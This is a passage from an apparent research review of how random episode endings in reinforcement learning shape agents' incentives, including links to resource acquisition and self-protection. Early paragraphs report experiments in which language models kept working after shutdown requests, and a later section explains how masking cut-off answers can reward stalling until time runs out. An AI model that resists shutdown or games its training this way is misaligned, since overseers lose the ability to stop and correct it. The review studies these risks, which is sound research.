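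Thorstad also criticises the argument by Krakovna and Kramar that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, however strangely that function behaves outside training. Thorstad replies that learning generalises better than this. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

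The experimental evidence is also open to dispute. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down, which suggests that unclear instructions caused at least some of the resistance.

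In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and observed how seven current models responded. They reduced one source of ambiguity by letting the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They did not vary how the models were trained, so they did not test whether random endings cause resistance. They also measured only what a model did once a request arrived, so an agent that had prevented its operator from sending one, as the b/h calculation would favour, would have counted as fully compliant.

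Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4%. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models continued after confirming that the request was genuine, and these cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions.

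Suspicion about the request was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench 2, at 39% of failures. Depending on the dataset, models said the task should take priority in 12% to 26% of failures, and that the work was nearly finished in 5% to 14%. An agent that values completing its task has more to lose from stopping near the end. The results on SWE-bench Verified fit this, with the failure rate rising from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late in them. But on Terminal-Bench 2, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish what caused a model to continue.

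Without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had one of the lower failure rates on genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones, while Qwen stopped for none.

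## When does cutting episodes at random make a learner discount?

Even when the agent can't influence the ending, a learner discounts only if the training software counts rewards after the cut as zero. One common alternative is bootstrapping, which removes the discount by replacing the missing rewards with the learner's own estimate of them. Another is masking, which leaves cut-off episodes out of the training update. This removes most or all of the discount, but it can also make running out of time better for the agent than giving a wrong answer.

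### Zero reward after the cut

Many learners keep an estimate of each state's value, the total reward they expect from that state onwards. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the old state towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the new state. If the episode has ended and nothing follows, the target is the reward alone.

Suppose each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode, the training code applies no discount, and the agent receives reward r and moves to a state with value V. The target is r + V in 95% of cases and r in 5%, so it averages r + 0.95V, the same target that a learner with a discount factor of 0.95 would use in an environment without cuts. A learner that keeps no value estimates also discounts, because it adds up only the rewards received before each episode ends.

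A fixed limit can have a similar effect if the agent can't observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with goals in two opposite corners, one worth 50 points and the other 20, and a penalty of 1 point per move. Every episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps. From cells that weren't next to a goal, about a third of moves reached the time limit, so the learner's average target included only about two thirds of the next cell's value. The trained agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

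When a fixed time limit is hidden from the agent, the resulting discount depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, each step there appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode, but if it leaves at once, that chance is zero. If episodes instead end at random with the same probability at every step, the discount is the same in every state.

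### Bootstrapping through the cut

If the learner bootstraps at the cut, its target is r + V whether or not the episode has ended. The random ending then doesn't change the average target, so it doesn't make the learner discount. The developer still needs an explicit discount factor to keep the estimates finite.

Suppose a developer uses γ = 0.99 with the 5% chance of ending at each step. If the learner counts no reward after the cut, the combined discount factor is 0.9405, and a tool that triples earnings is worth up to 17 steps of setup. If it instead bootstraps at the cut, the factor is 0.99 and the tool is worth up to 109 steps.

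Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when the real task has no time limit and the developer cuts episodes only to give the agent more varied experience. In their grid, the bootstrapping agent learned to head for the 50-point corner from every cell, although no training episode lasted more than three steps. Because episodes started all over the grid, the high value of cells near that corner could spread from cell to cell. Another agent learned to control a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, then kept it hopping for at least a million steps. Bootstrapping therefore suits a developer who wants the agent to look beyond the limit, but not one who ends episodes at random to discourage slow investments.

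A developer could easily turn on bootstrapping by accident. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) advises bootstrapping when something outside the task cuts the episode off (truncation), but not when the task itself ends (termination). In its example of a race with a set number of laps, the agent can cross the finish line at a speed that would cause a crash moments later if finishing is a termination, but learns to drive as if the race would continue if finishing is a truncation.

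The library's standard time limit truncates episodes, so making that limit random would produce no discount in an algorithm that follows this advice. To get a discount, a developer would have to make the environment report a termination instead.

Updating old code can have the same effect. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* replaces a formula that ignored the next state's value after any ending with one that ignores it only after a termination. A project that relied on random time limits for its discount would lose that discount, probably without an error message. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, also keeps termination and truncation separate, and it saves the last observation of each episode so that algorithms can bootstrap from it.

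Bootstrapping is only as good as the learner's estimates. Pardo and colleagues note that when short episodes always start in the same place, the agent may never explore much of the environment. A miner that has rarely finished a pickaxe may misjudge the value of a half-made one, so it may neglect slow investments even though its objective doesn't discount them. Varied starting states reduce this problem.

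### Masking and the chance of finishing

Developers often train language models with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of an unfinished attempt, so it has no estimate to bootstrap from when an attempt is cut off. The developer has to either score that attempt or leave it out.

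*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for language models, argues that penalising every cut-off answer adds noise, because the model loses reward for sound but long reasoning. Its overlong filtering method leaves those answers out of the training loss. Adding this to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36. Answers were cut off at a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text a language model produces one at a time.

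To see what masking does to the objective, suppose that success earns 1 point and failure earns 0. Let F be the chance that an attempt finishes in time, and p the success rate among attempts that finish. If cut-off attempts score zero, the expected reward is F·p. Training follows its gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the policy that raises the expected reward fastest:

∇(F·p) = F∇p + p∇F

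The term F∇p trains the learner to succeed more often in the attempts that finish, and p∇F trains it to finish more often. The discount comes from p∇F, because slow plans finish less often.

With masking, only finished attempts affect the policy, each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline b. The rewards contribute ∇(F·p) on average, and subtracting the baseline takes away b∇F. If the baseline is the mean reward of the finished attempts, then b = p and the average update is

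∇(F·p) − p∇F = F∇p

The agent no longer has an incentive to finish. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derive this result for a fixed limit. Their version doesn't include the factor F because they average over finished attempts only. The argument also holds for a random limit that the agent can't affect or foresee.

Masking therefore changes the answer in the earlier example, where the agent attempts a task once, by either a direct route of 12 steps or a prepared route of 20. The table shows the quantities compared in training when each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode.

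| Treatment of cut-off attempts | Quantity compared | Direct route | Prepared route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | F·p | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Masking | p | 60% | 90% |
| Bootstrapping with exact estimates | Success rate without cuts | 60% | 90% |

Giving cut-off attempts zero reward narrowly favours the direct route, while masking them clearly favours the prepared one. If the agent takes each route half the time, 72% of its finished attempts succeed. Relative to that baseline, finished attempts on the prepared route average 18 percentage points higher, and those on the direct route average 12 points lower.

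Raising the termination probability doesn't change which route masking favours. At 20% per step, the prepared route would complete the task in 1% of attempts and the direct route in 4%. Masking would still push the agent towards preparing, but only weakly, because few attempts would finish.

The baseline also matters. If the group average counts cut-off attempts as zeros, as the formula in *DAPO* suggests, then b = F·p and the average update is F∇p + (1 − F)p∇F. The update therefore keeps a share 1 − F of the incentive to finish. When the two routes are equally common, that share is 55%, which is too little to stop the update from favouring preparation.

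### Running out of time on purpose

A cut-off attempt that gets zero reward scores the same as a wrong answer. If the attempt is masked instead, it doesn't count, so an agent whose attempt is going badly can do better by never answering.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts go well and would succeed 90% of the time, while the other half go badly and would succeed 30% of the time. The limit is long enough for any attempt to finish. If the agent always answers, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it keeps working on the bad attempts until the software cuts them off, it succeeds on 90% of the attempts it finishes but only 45% of all attempts. Giving cut-off attempts zero reward favours answering every time, whereas masking them with b = p favours stalling.

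Zhou and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They used PPO, a method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward and supplies the baseline. When they masked cut-off attempts for both networks, the average reward of finished attempts rose, but almost every attempt eventually ran past the limit and the overall reward stayed low. The model had no incentive to finish under this objective, so the result doesn't show that it stalled deliberately.

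When Zhou and colleagues let the critic learn from every attempt and masked cut-off attempts only for the policy, fewer attempts overran and overall reward was higher. Without any masking, reward collapsed repeatedly. These comparisons used one training run each, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Other experiments also found that masking lengthens answers. *UloRL* (2025) reports that answers grew rapidly under overlong filtering, so it gave cut-off answers zero reward instead. *VL Norm* (2025) compared several methods and found that masking produced the longest answers, while a penalty that increased with length produced the shortest. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking more of the cut-off answers made a coding model's answers lengthen faster and settle closer to the length limit. The model's performance rose quickly and then declined.

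Whether masking helps seems to depend on how tight the limit is. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking helped in an early stage of training, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, when the limit was about 32,000, the model did better without masking and wrote shorter answers.

Without masking, a model can learn to fit the limit. *PAEC* (2026) describes training with a limit of 3,072 tokens, where a cut-off answer could not reliably earn a positive reward. About a tenth of the answers exceeded the limit at first, and the share fell during training. All these experiments used fixed limits, so they support the argument about incentives but don't measure the effect of random endings.

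### When every attempt scores the same

Cutting too many attempts can stop a group-based learner from learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good attempts reached the length limit. Masking discarded most of the data, and the few attempts left in each group rarely differed in score. Learning stalled without any warning in the training statistics, and raising the limit fixed the problem.

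Giving cut-off attempts zero reward can have the same effect. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) proves that if the software cuts off every attempt in a group before its only answer, all the scores equal the average and the update is zero. The paper puts several problems in each attempt, so an agent can earn reward for two correct answers even if the cut comes during the third. This replaces a single outcome reward with a series of smaller ones. The trainer must not mask the cut-off attempts, because that would discard the answers completed before the cut.

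Groups of attempts with no success are already common in agent training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent eight attempts at each task, with at most 60 turns per attempt. Every attempt failed in 51% of the groups that their standard method sampled.

Random endings would make this problem worse for long tasks. With a 5% chance of ending at each step, only about one in 3,600 groups of eight attempts at a 200-step task would contain a finished attempt.

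### Rare late payoffs

When an agent earns reward at every step, the learner gets some information even from short episodes, but none about investments that take many steps to return a reward. Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that the equivalence between random endings and discounting "only holds in expectation". If each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode, 7.7% of episodes are still running 50 steps after the first, and 0.6% after 100.

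Suppose a tool takes 50 steps to make and raises the miner's earnings from 1 point per step to 20. Making the tool first returns 30.8 points on average, against 20 for digging at once. But the miner earns nothing in 92% of the episodes in which it starts on the tool, and an average of 400 points in the rest. A learner would need about 800 episodes of each policy before the difference in average return reached twice its standard error. With an explicit discount factor of 0.95 and no random endings, each policy would return the same amount every time, so one run of each, about 200 steps long, would be enough to compare them.

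An agent that rarely tries the tool would learn even more slowly. If it starts on the tool in 1% of episodes, it sees the benefit in only one episode in 1,300. Most of its other attempts return nothing, which is below the average, so each of these makes the agent less likely to try again. The expected update still favours the tool, but the agent may stop trying to make the tool before it reaches a payoff.

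The noise can also mislead the learner in the other direction. A tool-making episode that lasts more than 100 steps returns over 1,000 points. One such episode could push the learner strongly towards the tool, even at a termination probability where making it lowers the expected return.

During training, random endings may therefore discourage slow investments more than the equivalent discount factor would. The extra effect comes from the agent's failure to discover what the tool is worth, so it would probably be smaller for an agent that already knew, such as a language model that had read about similar tools or previously trained in longer episodes.

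Theory suggests that a suitable algorithm can avoid much of this problem. Mandal and colleagues prove that for geometric endings, the upper bound on their algorithm's regret grows with the mean episode length to the power of 1.5. They note that this matches the best possible rate for learning with an ordinary discount factor. Their algorithm starts with high value estimates for untried actions, so it keeps testing slow investments until the evidence counts against them. However, it needs a table of every state and action, which is possible only in small environments.

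### Policy gradients with random lengths

Ribera Borrell and colleagues studied how random episode lengths affect policy gradient methods. If the learner sums the contributions of all steps in each episode, the usual formula is correct even when the policy influences the episode's length. A version that instead averages over the states the agent visits must be multiplied by the mean episode length.

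Leaving out this multiplier makes the effective learning rate, which sets the size of each update, change whenever the mean episode length changes during training. Developers sometimes leave it out because they assume it only rescales the learning rate by a fixed factor. In a task where a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, the mean length fell from about 10,000 steps to about 100, so leaving out the multiplier made the effective learning rate about 100 times higher by the end than at the start.

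Learners using the correct formulas performed better in this task and learned faster with a simulated robot arm. In a simulation of molecular motion, they learned about twice as fast. Ribera Borrell and colleagues made the comparison fair by first choosing the best learning rate for each method.

Episodes in these experiments ended when the agent reached a target, not at a constant random rate. If an episode ends with the same independent probability h at every step, and nothing else ends it, its mean length is 1/h under every policy, and leaving out the multiplier does no harm. If completing the task also ends the episode, the mean length depends on the policy. When h is 5%, it is 9.2 steps for the direct route and 12.8 for the prepared one. Leaving out the multiplier would then change how fast the agent learns but not which route is better.

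### Random endings as a way to measure discounted returns

Researchers who have already chosen a discounted return as their objective also use geometric endings to estimate it. With γ = 0.95, stopping after exactly 50 steps would miss 7.7% of the infinite discounted sum for a steady income. Ending the run with a 5% chance after each step and adding up the undiscounted rewards gives the correct value on average. Zhang, Koppel, Zhu and Başar used geometric stopping times to get unbiased estimates for policy gradient methods in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2020).

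A developer can reduce the noise by splitting the discount between random endings and an explicit factor. For a combined factor of 0.95, the explicit factor and the chance of continuing at each step could both be about 0.975. Then 28% of episodes would last beyond the 50-step setup, compared with 7.7% when random endings supply the whole discount. The learner would need about 130 episodes of each policy, rather than 800, to tell whether the tool was worthwhile, although episodes would be twice as long on average.

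Random cuts can also save computation without making the learner discount. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) let a language model finish each answer, score the full answer, then train on only the part before a random cut-off. To correct for the missing tokens, they divide each remaining token's contribution to the update by the probability of keeping that token. The update is then the same on average as if they had used the whole answer, but it varies more. With a constant 5% chance of stopping at each token, they would have to multiply the contribution of a token 50 places after the first by 13, and of one 100 places after the first by 169. They choose the cut-off probabilities for each problem to limit this variation.

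Even without the correction, cutting the answer after scoring it would not discourage preparation, because the early tokens, where the model decides whether to prepare, would still get full credit for the final result.

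## What happened when language models were trained with random limits?

Several teams have trained language models under limits that vary from one attempt to the next. The models got better at finishing when time was short and did about as well as before when it was plentiful. The teams wanted efficient and reliable models. They weren't trying to make the models less acquisitive, and they didn't measure early resource acquisition.

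### Scoring the same thinking at several limits

A reasoning model writes out its thinking and then gives a short answer. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnytimeReasoner, a method for training a model to give its best answer so far whenever its thinking is stopped, so that an online service could cut thinking short at busy times. The method trains the model to do well on average across a set of possible limits, which in the main experiments were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

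In each attempt, the model thinks for up to 8,000 tokens. The software copies the thinking up to each limit, has the model write four short answers from each copy, and checks them. It then multiplies the average score at each limit by the probability of drawing that limit, and adds the results to get the reward.

If the four limits are equally likely and a correct answer stays correct, an answer that is first correct by 2,000 tokens earns 1 point, one by 4,000 earns 0.75, one by 6,000 earns 0.5 and one by 8,000 earns 0.25. Each figure is the chance that a randomly drawn limit leaves enough time for the answer, so the reward follows a survival function. Later delays reduce the reward by a larger proportion. A delay from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens reduces it by a quarter, while a delay from 6,000 to 8,000 reduces it by half.

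Qi and colleagues also tried a distribution that favours long limits, giving the four limits, from shortest to longest, probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A correct answer ready by the first, second, third or fourth limit then earns an average reward of 1, 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. This can change which approach is better. Suppose a quick method finds the answer by 2,000 tokens 60% of the time, while a careful one finds it by 6,000 tokens 90% of the time and has no answer before then. With equally likely limits, the quick method earns 0.60 on average and the careful one 0.45. With the distribution that favours long limits, the quick method still earns 0.60, but the careful one earns 0.63.

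Training scores every attempt at all four limits instead of interrupting the model at a randomly drawn one. This gives the exact average over the possible limits, so the learner avoids the noise that comes from seeing only a few long episodes. The model also has to think without knowing when it will have to answer.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,315 mathematics problems and tested it on five other sets. The table gives its average accuracy across 32 limits of up to 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy at the full 8,000.

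| Training | Across all limits | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, thinking scored only at 8,000 | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, long limits more likely | 45.6% | 52.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, limits equally likely | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Random limits account for only part of the improvement. The version that scored thinking only at 8,000 tokens beat GRPO by 1.9 points across the range of limits. Scoring it at random, equally likely limits added another 1.1 points. The version without random limits was still trained to write answers from thinking cut off at all four points, and it used a better baseline for judging attempts, which reduced the noise in training. At the full 8,000 tokens, random limits made almost no difference.

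Another experiment by Qi and colleagues comes closer to isolating the discount. They changed only the reward for thinking in GRPO, using the distribution that favours long limits. Accuracy rose both across the range of limits and at the full limit. The model also used clearly fewer tokens, even when all 8,000 were available, which is what a discount on late answers should produce.

They also tried explicit penalties for length. Under one of these, a correct answer that used all 8,000 tokens still scored 0.8 points, a much smaller reduction than equally likely limits impose. The penalties shortened the thinking too, but they lowered accuracy and made training unstable, probably because a length penalty gives every token in the attempt the same score. AnytimeReasoner credits each part of the thinking only with the scores at later limits, which helps the learner find the part that produced the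 answer.

Explicit discounts can work better than that. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), discounting the reward for a correct answer made answers substantially shorter on several mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy, which fell only once answers became too short. The paper also proves that when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the chance of success first and minimises length second. A discount that mild would remove wasted steps, but it wouldn't deter an agent from any preparation that made success more likely.

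### Turn limits that the agent can see

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied random limits to agents that act over many turns. Its method, BudgetMix, randomly sets each task's limit to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the maximum number of turns, with equal probability. Before every action, the agent receives its limit and the number of turns remaining. An agent that runs out of turns before succeeding gets zero reward, and the training software neither masks the attempt nor bootstraps.

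With GRPO, all 16 attempts at a task share one limit. Otherwise, an attempt could beat the group's average merely because it had more time.

Zhu and colleagues trained the models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with three learning algorithms on four kinds of task: crossing a grid in up to 70 turns, writing programs with feedback from tests in up to ten, using software tools in up to 24, and querying databases in up to ten. They counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

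Compared with training at the full limit, BudgetMix raised the share of tasks solved by 7.5 percentage points when the agent had a quarter of the maximum turns, 5.3 points with half and 4.0 points with three quarters. With all the turns available, the average gain was 1.3 points and BudgetMix did better in 22 of 24 comparisons, so practice with short limits didn't reduce the agents' ability to use long ones.

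When turns were limited, agents trained at the full limit sometimes did worse than untrained ones. With a quarter of the turns, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model solved 42.8% of the programming tasks. It solved 31.5% after ordinary GRPO training and 45.5% after BudgetMix. The tasks were still solvable under the shorter limit, because an agent can in principle solve any of them with its first submission.

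The agents may have learned little from the shortest limits on some tasks. With a quarter of the turns, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved only 3% of the tool-use tasks, so many groups of attempts probably had no successes for GRPO to learn from.

Because the agent can see its limit, BudgetMix doesn't discount slow plans the way a hidden limit would. Take the earlier choice between a direct route, with 12 steps and a 60% chance of success, and a prepared one, with 20 steps and a 90% chance. Suppose the maximum is 30 steps and BudgetMix draws limits of 3, 6, 9 and so on. If the limit were hidden, the direct route would succeed 42% of the time and the prepared one 36%, so the agent should never prepare. If the agent can see the limit, it should prepare when it has at least 21 steps, which is in 40% of episodes, and take the direct route otherwise. It then succeeds 54% of the time.

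### Relying on later turns

To find out why agents trained at the full limit did badly in short episodes, Zhu and colleagues put a trained agent and an untrained one in the same situations and rated each agent's next action. For programming, the rating was the share of tests the agent's program passed. For the grid, it was the value of the move, assuming perfect play afterward.

The trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. When the researchers first introduced a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained agent was also more likely to complete the task after a mistake (38.5% against 22.9% for programming, and 51.3% against 38.6% for the grid). During training on programming tasks, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average rating of single actions fell by 0.10. With BudgetMix, the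 reward for whole attempts also rose, but the quality of single actions held steady or improved slightly.

These results suggest that an agent with plenty of turns learns to rely on repairing its mistakes later. A careless first program does little harm when nine more submissions remain, but it can make the agent fail the task when only one remains. Relying on later repairs resembles early resource acquisition in one way: both help only if the episode lasts long enough.

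However, an action that scores poorly can still help the agent later. An agent might submit a rough program to find out which tests fail, and the programming measure doesn't count what the agent learns. Some of the apparent decline in quality could therefore be sensible information gathering. This explanation fits the grid less well, because moves there have predictable results.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that use a computer's command line. Those trained at the longest horizon were the most persistent in recovering from errors, but they sometimes kept correcting a working script until they broke it. On one text-editing task, they succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while agents trained at half that horizon succeeded in five of eight and took 13. Eight attempts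 are too few to establish a difference in success, but the difference in length extended beyond this task. Among successful runs, 81% finished within 20 rounds at the longest horizon, compared with 89% at half that horizon.

Long limits can also affect how an agent explores early in training. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web-browsing agents with a 20-step limit at first came to associate actions such as going back or trying random links with high reward, and they learned more slowly than agents with shorter limits. But on complex websites where the task required exploration, the agents with long limits eventually did better. A shorter limit can therefore suppress useful exploration as well as aimless exploration.

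### Limits that change during training

Developers often choose limits to save compute. The coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* had 60 turns per attempt in training and 150 in testing. The training limit was lower because each update required several attempts at every task. Other methods change the limit as training proceeds. ThinkPrune, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes, gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds a hard limit and lowers the limit after each round of training. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) tells the model how many tokens to use and reduces that number exponentially.

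*BudgetThinker* (2025) combines a schedule with random limits. Training starts with a limit of 6,000 tokens, which falls in stages to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. In a final phase, the software draws one of these four limits at random. Markers in the text show the model each time it has used another eighth of its limit.

Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, keep the limits random throughout but adapt their distribution to the model's progress. They sort mathematics problems into groups by difficulty and draw each limit from a bell curve between 256 and 4,096 tokens. The curve's centre moves down as the model solves more of a group's problems. With their settings and a starting centre of 1,500 tokens, the centre is about 2,500 tokens for a group the model solves 10% of the time and about 810 for one it solves 90% of the time.

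This weakens the discount on slow methods where the model is failing and strengthens it where the model already succeeds. That makes sense for mathematics, but an agent with real tools would get the most time to prepare when the ordinary method isn't working. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models took tempting shortcuts more often in that situation.

The schedule made only a small difference. On one benchmark, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 60.4%, while the full method reached 61.5%. The paper's text sometimes contradicts its tables. At one point, it describes an accuracy of 61.5% as surpassing one of 62.4%.

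Rahman and colleagues add a progress reward, which is positive when more thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one and negative when it does the reverse. They present it partly as a penalty for overthinking. Over a whole attempt, these changes cancel out except for the score at the last cut-off, so the progress reward slightly weakens the discount on late answers. With their settings and four cut-offs, an answer that is correct only at the last cut-off earns 30% as much as one that is correct from the first, compared with 25% without the progress reward.

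In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) adjust the limit during training but don't draw it at random. Their software records the lengths of the agent's 100 most recent successful attempts, finds the number of steps within which 90% of them finished, and adds ten. It then moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards that number. All tasks share the same limit at any point in training, and an attempt that reaches it without finishing gets zero reward.

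Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method succeeded in 39.5% of attempts, compared with 21.5% after training with a fixed limit of 15 steps and 31.1% with a fixed limit of 50. The best schedule that only raised the limit reached 37.3%, and that 2.2-point gap is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The method had a larger lead with a 14-billion-parameter model, at 77.9% against 67.5% for the next best method, but they ran each of those comparisons only once.

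An adaptive limit can also get stuck at a low value. When Zhang and colleagues left out the ten extra steps, the limit sank to about seven steps and the success rate to 15%. Only attempts that finished in time could enter the record, so short successes kept the limit short. Slow preparation would disappear from such a training run even if it would have raised the success rate. Slow methods that succeed can also raise the limit, which makes room for slower ones. Raising the limit earns the agent no reward within an episode, so the agent has no direct incentive to do it.

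### Choices for a developer

A developer who uses varying limits has to choose a distribution and a maximum length, and decide whether to announce the limit and how to reward unfinished work. Four of the methods make these choices differently.

| Method | How the software sets the limit | Does the model know it? | Reward at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnytimeReasoner (Qi and colleagues) | Four lengths up to 8,000 tokens, equally likely or favouring long ones | No | Score for an answer based on the thinking so far |
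| BudgetMix (Zhu and colleagues) | Uniform from 10% to 100% of the maximum | Yes, with a count of remaining turns | Zero unless the task is complete |
| Curriculum budgets (Rahman and colleagues) | Bell curve up to 4,096 tokens, centred lower for problems the model often solves | Yes | Score for an answer so far, plus a progress reward |
| Elastic Horizon (Zhang and colleagues) | One limit of up to 50 steps, based on recent successes | Apparently not | Zero unless the task is complete |

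None of these methods uses a constant chance of ending at each step, so none reproduces an ordinary discount factor. All four have a hard maximum length, which makes any longer plan worthless. Under BudgetMix, a plan that needs every available turn can succeed in only a tenth of episodes. A geometric ending would also discount that plan, but it would not rule out longer ones.

Rewarding unfinished work can reverse the effect of a random limit. With four equally likely limits, the careful method in the earlier example averaged a reward of 0.45 and the quick one 0.60. If the model can still answer correctly 40% of the time when the software cuts the careful method off at 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, that method's average reward rises to 0.65, which makes it the better choice. Giving unfinished attempts no reward would therefore discourage slow preparation more strongly, but the model would have less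 information to learn from.

Zhu and colleagues told their agents the limit in both training and testing. They didn't test whether agents trained with BudgetMix would cope with a hidden limit, which would discourage slow investments in every episode more directly.

### Has anyone measured acquisition or self-protection?

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv returned no study that measured resource acquisition or self-protection under random limits. The searches covered papers from 2025 and 2026 that combined random or varied episode limits with power-seeking, resource acquisition, self-preservation or resistance to shutdown.

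The nearest work on self-protection is the DReST experiments of Cullen and colleagues, but those agents chose how long to run during training, so the results don't show what an agent learns when the length is random. Alparslan and colleagues measured worrying reasoning during reinforcement learning. In early results reported alongside their main ones, the share of worrying answers from a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 36% before reinforcement learning to 22% after it. But they compared stages of training, not training runs with different limits, so their results can't isolate the effect of episode length.

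The experiments with random limits are weak evidence about resource acquisition because most of their tasks left little to acquire. A model working on a mathematics problem can think for longer, but it can't obtain a password or another team's computing budget, and even the tool-use tasks supplied the tools. Shorter thinking and better first moves fit the idea that random limits discourage slow investments. But an agent could show both and still take the time to secure access that made later work easier.

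Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same agent under a fixed limit, an announced random limit and a hidden random limit, all with the same average length. The tasks would include an optional tool that takes several steps to obtain and helps only later. Researchers could then record how often each agent obtained the tool and how long the agent used it. To test self-protection, they could also include a way to delay the ending in some tasks and see which agents learned to use it.

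## Do people and AI models behave as discounters when the end is random, and would the habit last?

People and some language models change their behaviour when they learn that an interaction may end at any time, but neither consistently makes the choices that the discounting formula predicts. There is much less evidence on whether impatience learned under random endings would last after episodes stopped ending at random.

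### People who invest under a random ending

Economists use random endings to imitate an endless, discounted future in the laboratory. Noussair and Matheny (2000), in *An experimental study of decisions in dynamic optimization problems*, asked students to run an imaginary economy. In each round, a participant divided output between consumption, which earned money at once, and capital, which raised output in later rounds. For most participants, every round had a 10% chance of being the last. Another group played ten rounds, with payoffs that shrank by 10% per round and a final payment for any capital they held at the end. That payment equalled what the capital would have earned from round 11 onwards under the best plan, so the best plan was the same under both endings.

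Participants in the two groups that can be compared started with 3 units of capital, and the best plan was to build up towards 14. Most invested too little. In one late repetition of the task, ten of the 11 participants with the random ending finished with less capital than the best plan required. With the fixed ending, ten of 12 consumed too much in the early rounds.

Noussair and Matheny had suspected that risk aversion caused the low investment, because a risk-averse person would consume early in case the economy ended. The version with a fixed ending removed that uncertainty, and people still invested too little. With a technology whose returns to capital fell off more sharply, participants with the random ending tended to invest too much, so the direction of the error depended on the investment problem, not the ending.

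The ending may have affected how often participants binged, Noussair and Matheny's term for consuming as much as the rules allow in a round. Five of the 11 participants with the random ending binged at least once in the same late repetition, and binges were less common with the fixed ending. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in investment too. But nothing in the results suggests that people treat a random ending as a much stronger or weaker discount than an explicit one.

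*How Long is Forever in the Laboratory* (Jiang, Puzzello and Zhang, 2021) made a similar comparison in an economy with money. Participants produced goods in exchange for tokens that were useful only for buying goods later, so they took a loss now for a later benefit. Prices behaved similarly under random endings and under a fixed length with explicit discounting. But participants produced significantly less under explicit discounting, and their output under random endings was closer to the theoretical prediction.

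### Why people undervalue an asset that may vanish

The largest departure from the formula comes from markets for assets that may disappear. *Pricing Indefinitely Lived Assets*, by Duffy, Jiang and Xie, describes an experiment in which each unit of an asset paid its owner a fixed dividend every period until a random draw made the asset worthless. Like the miner's pickaxe, the asset was valuable only while the episode lasted. Participants traded it at about 40% of its expected total dividends, and the price stayed low as they gained experience.

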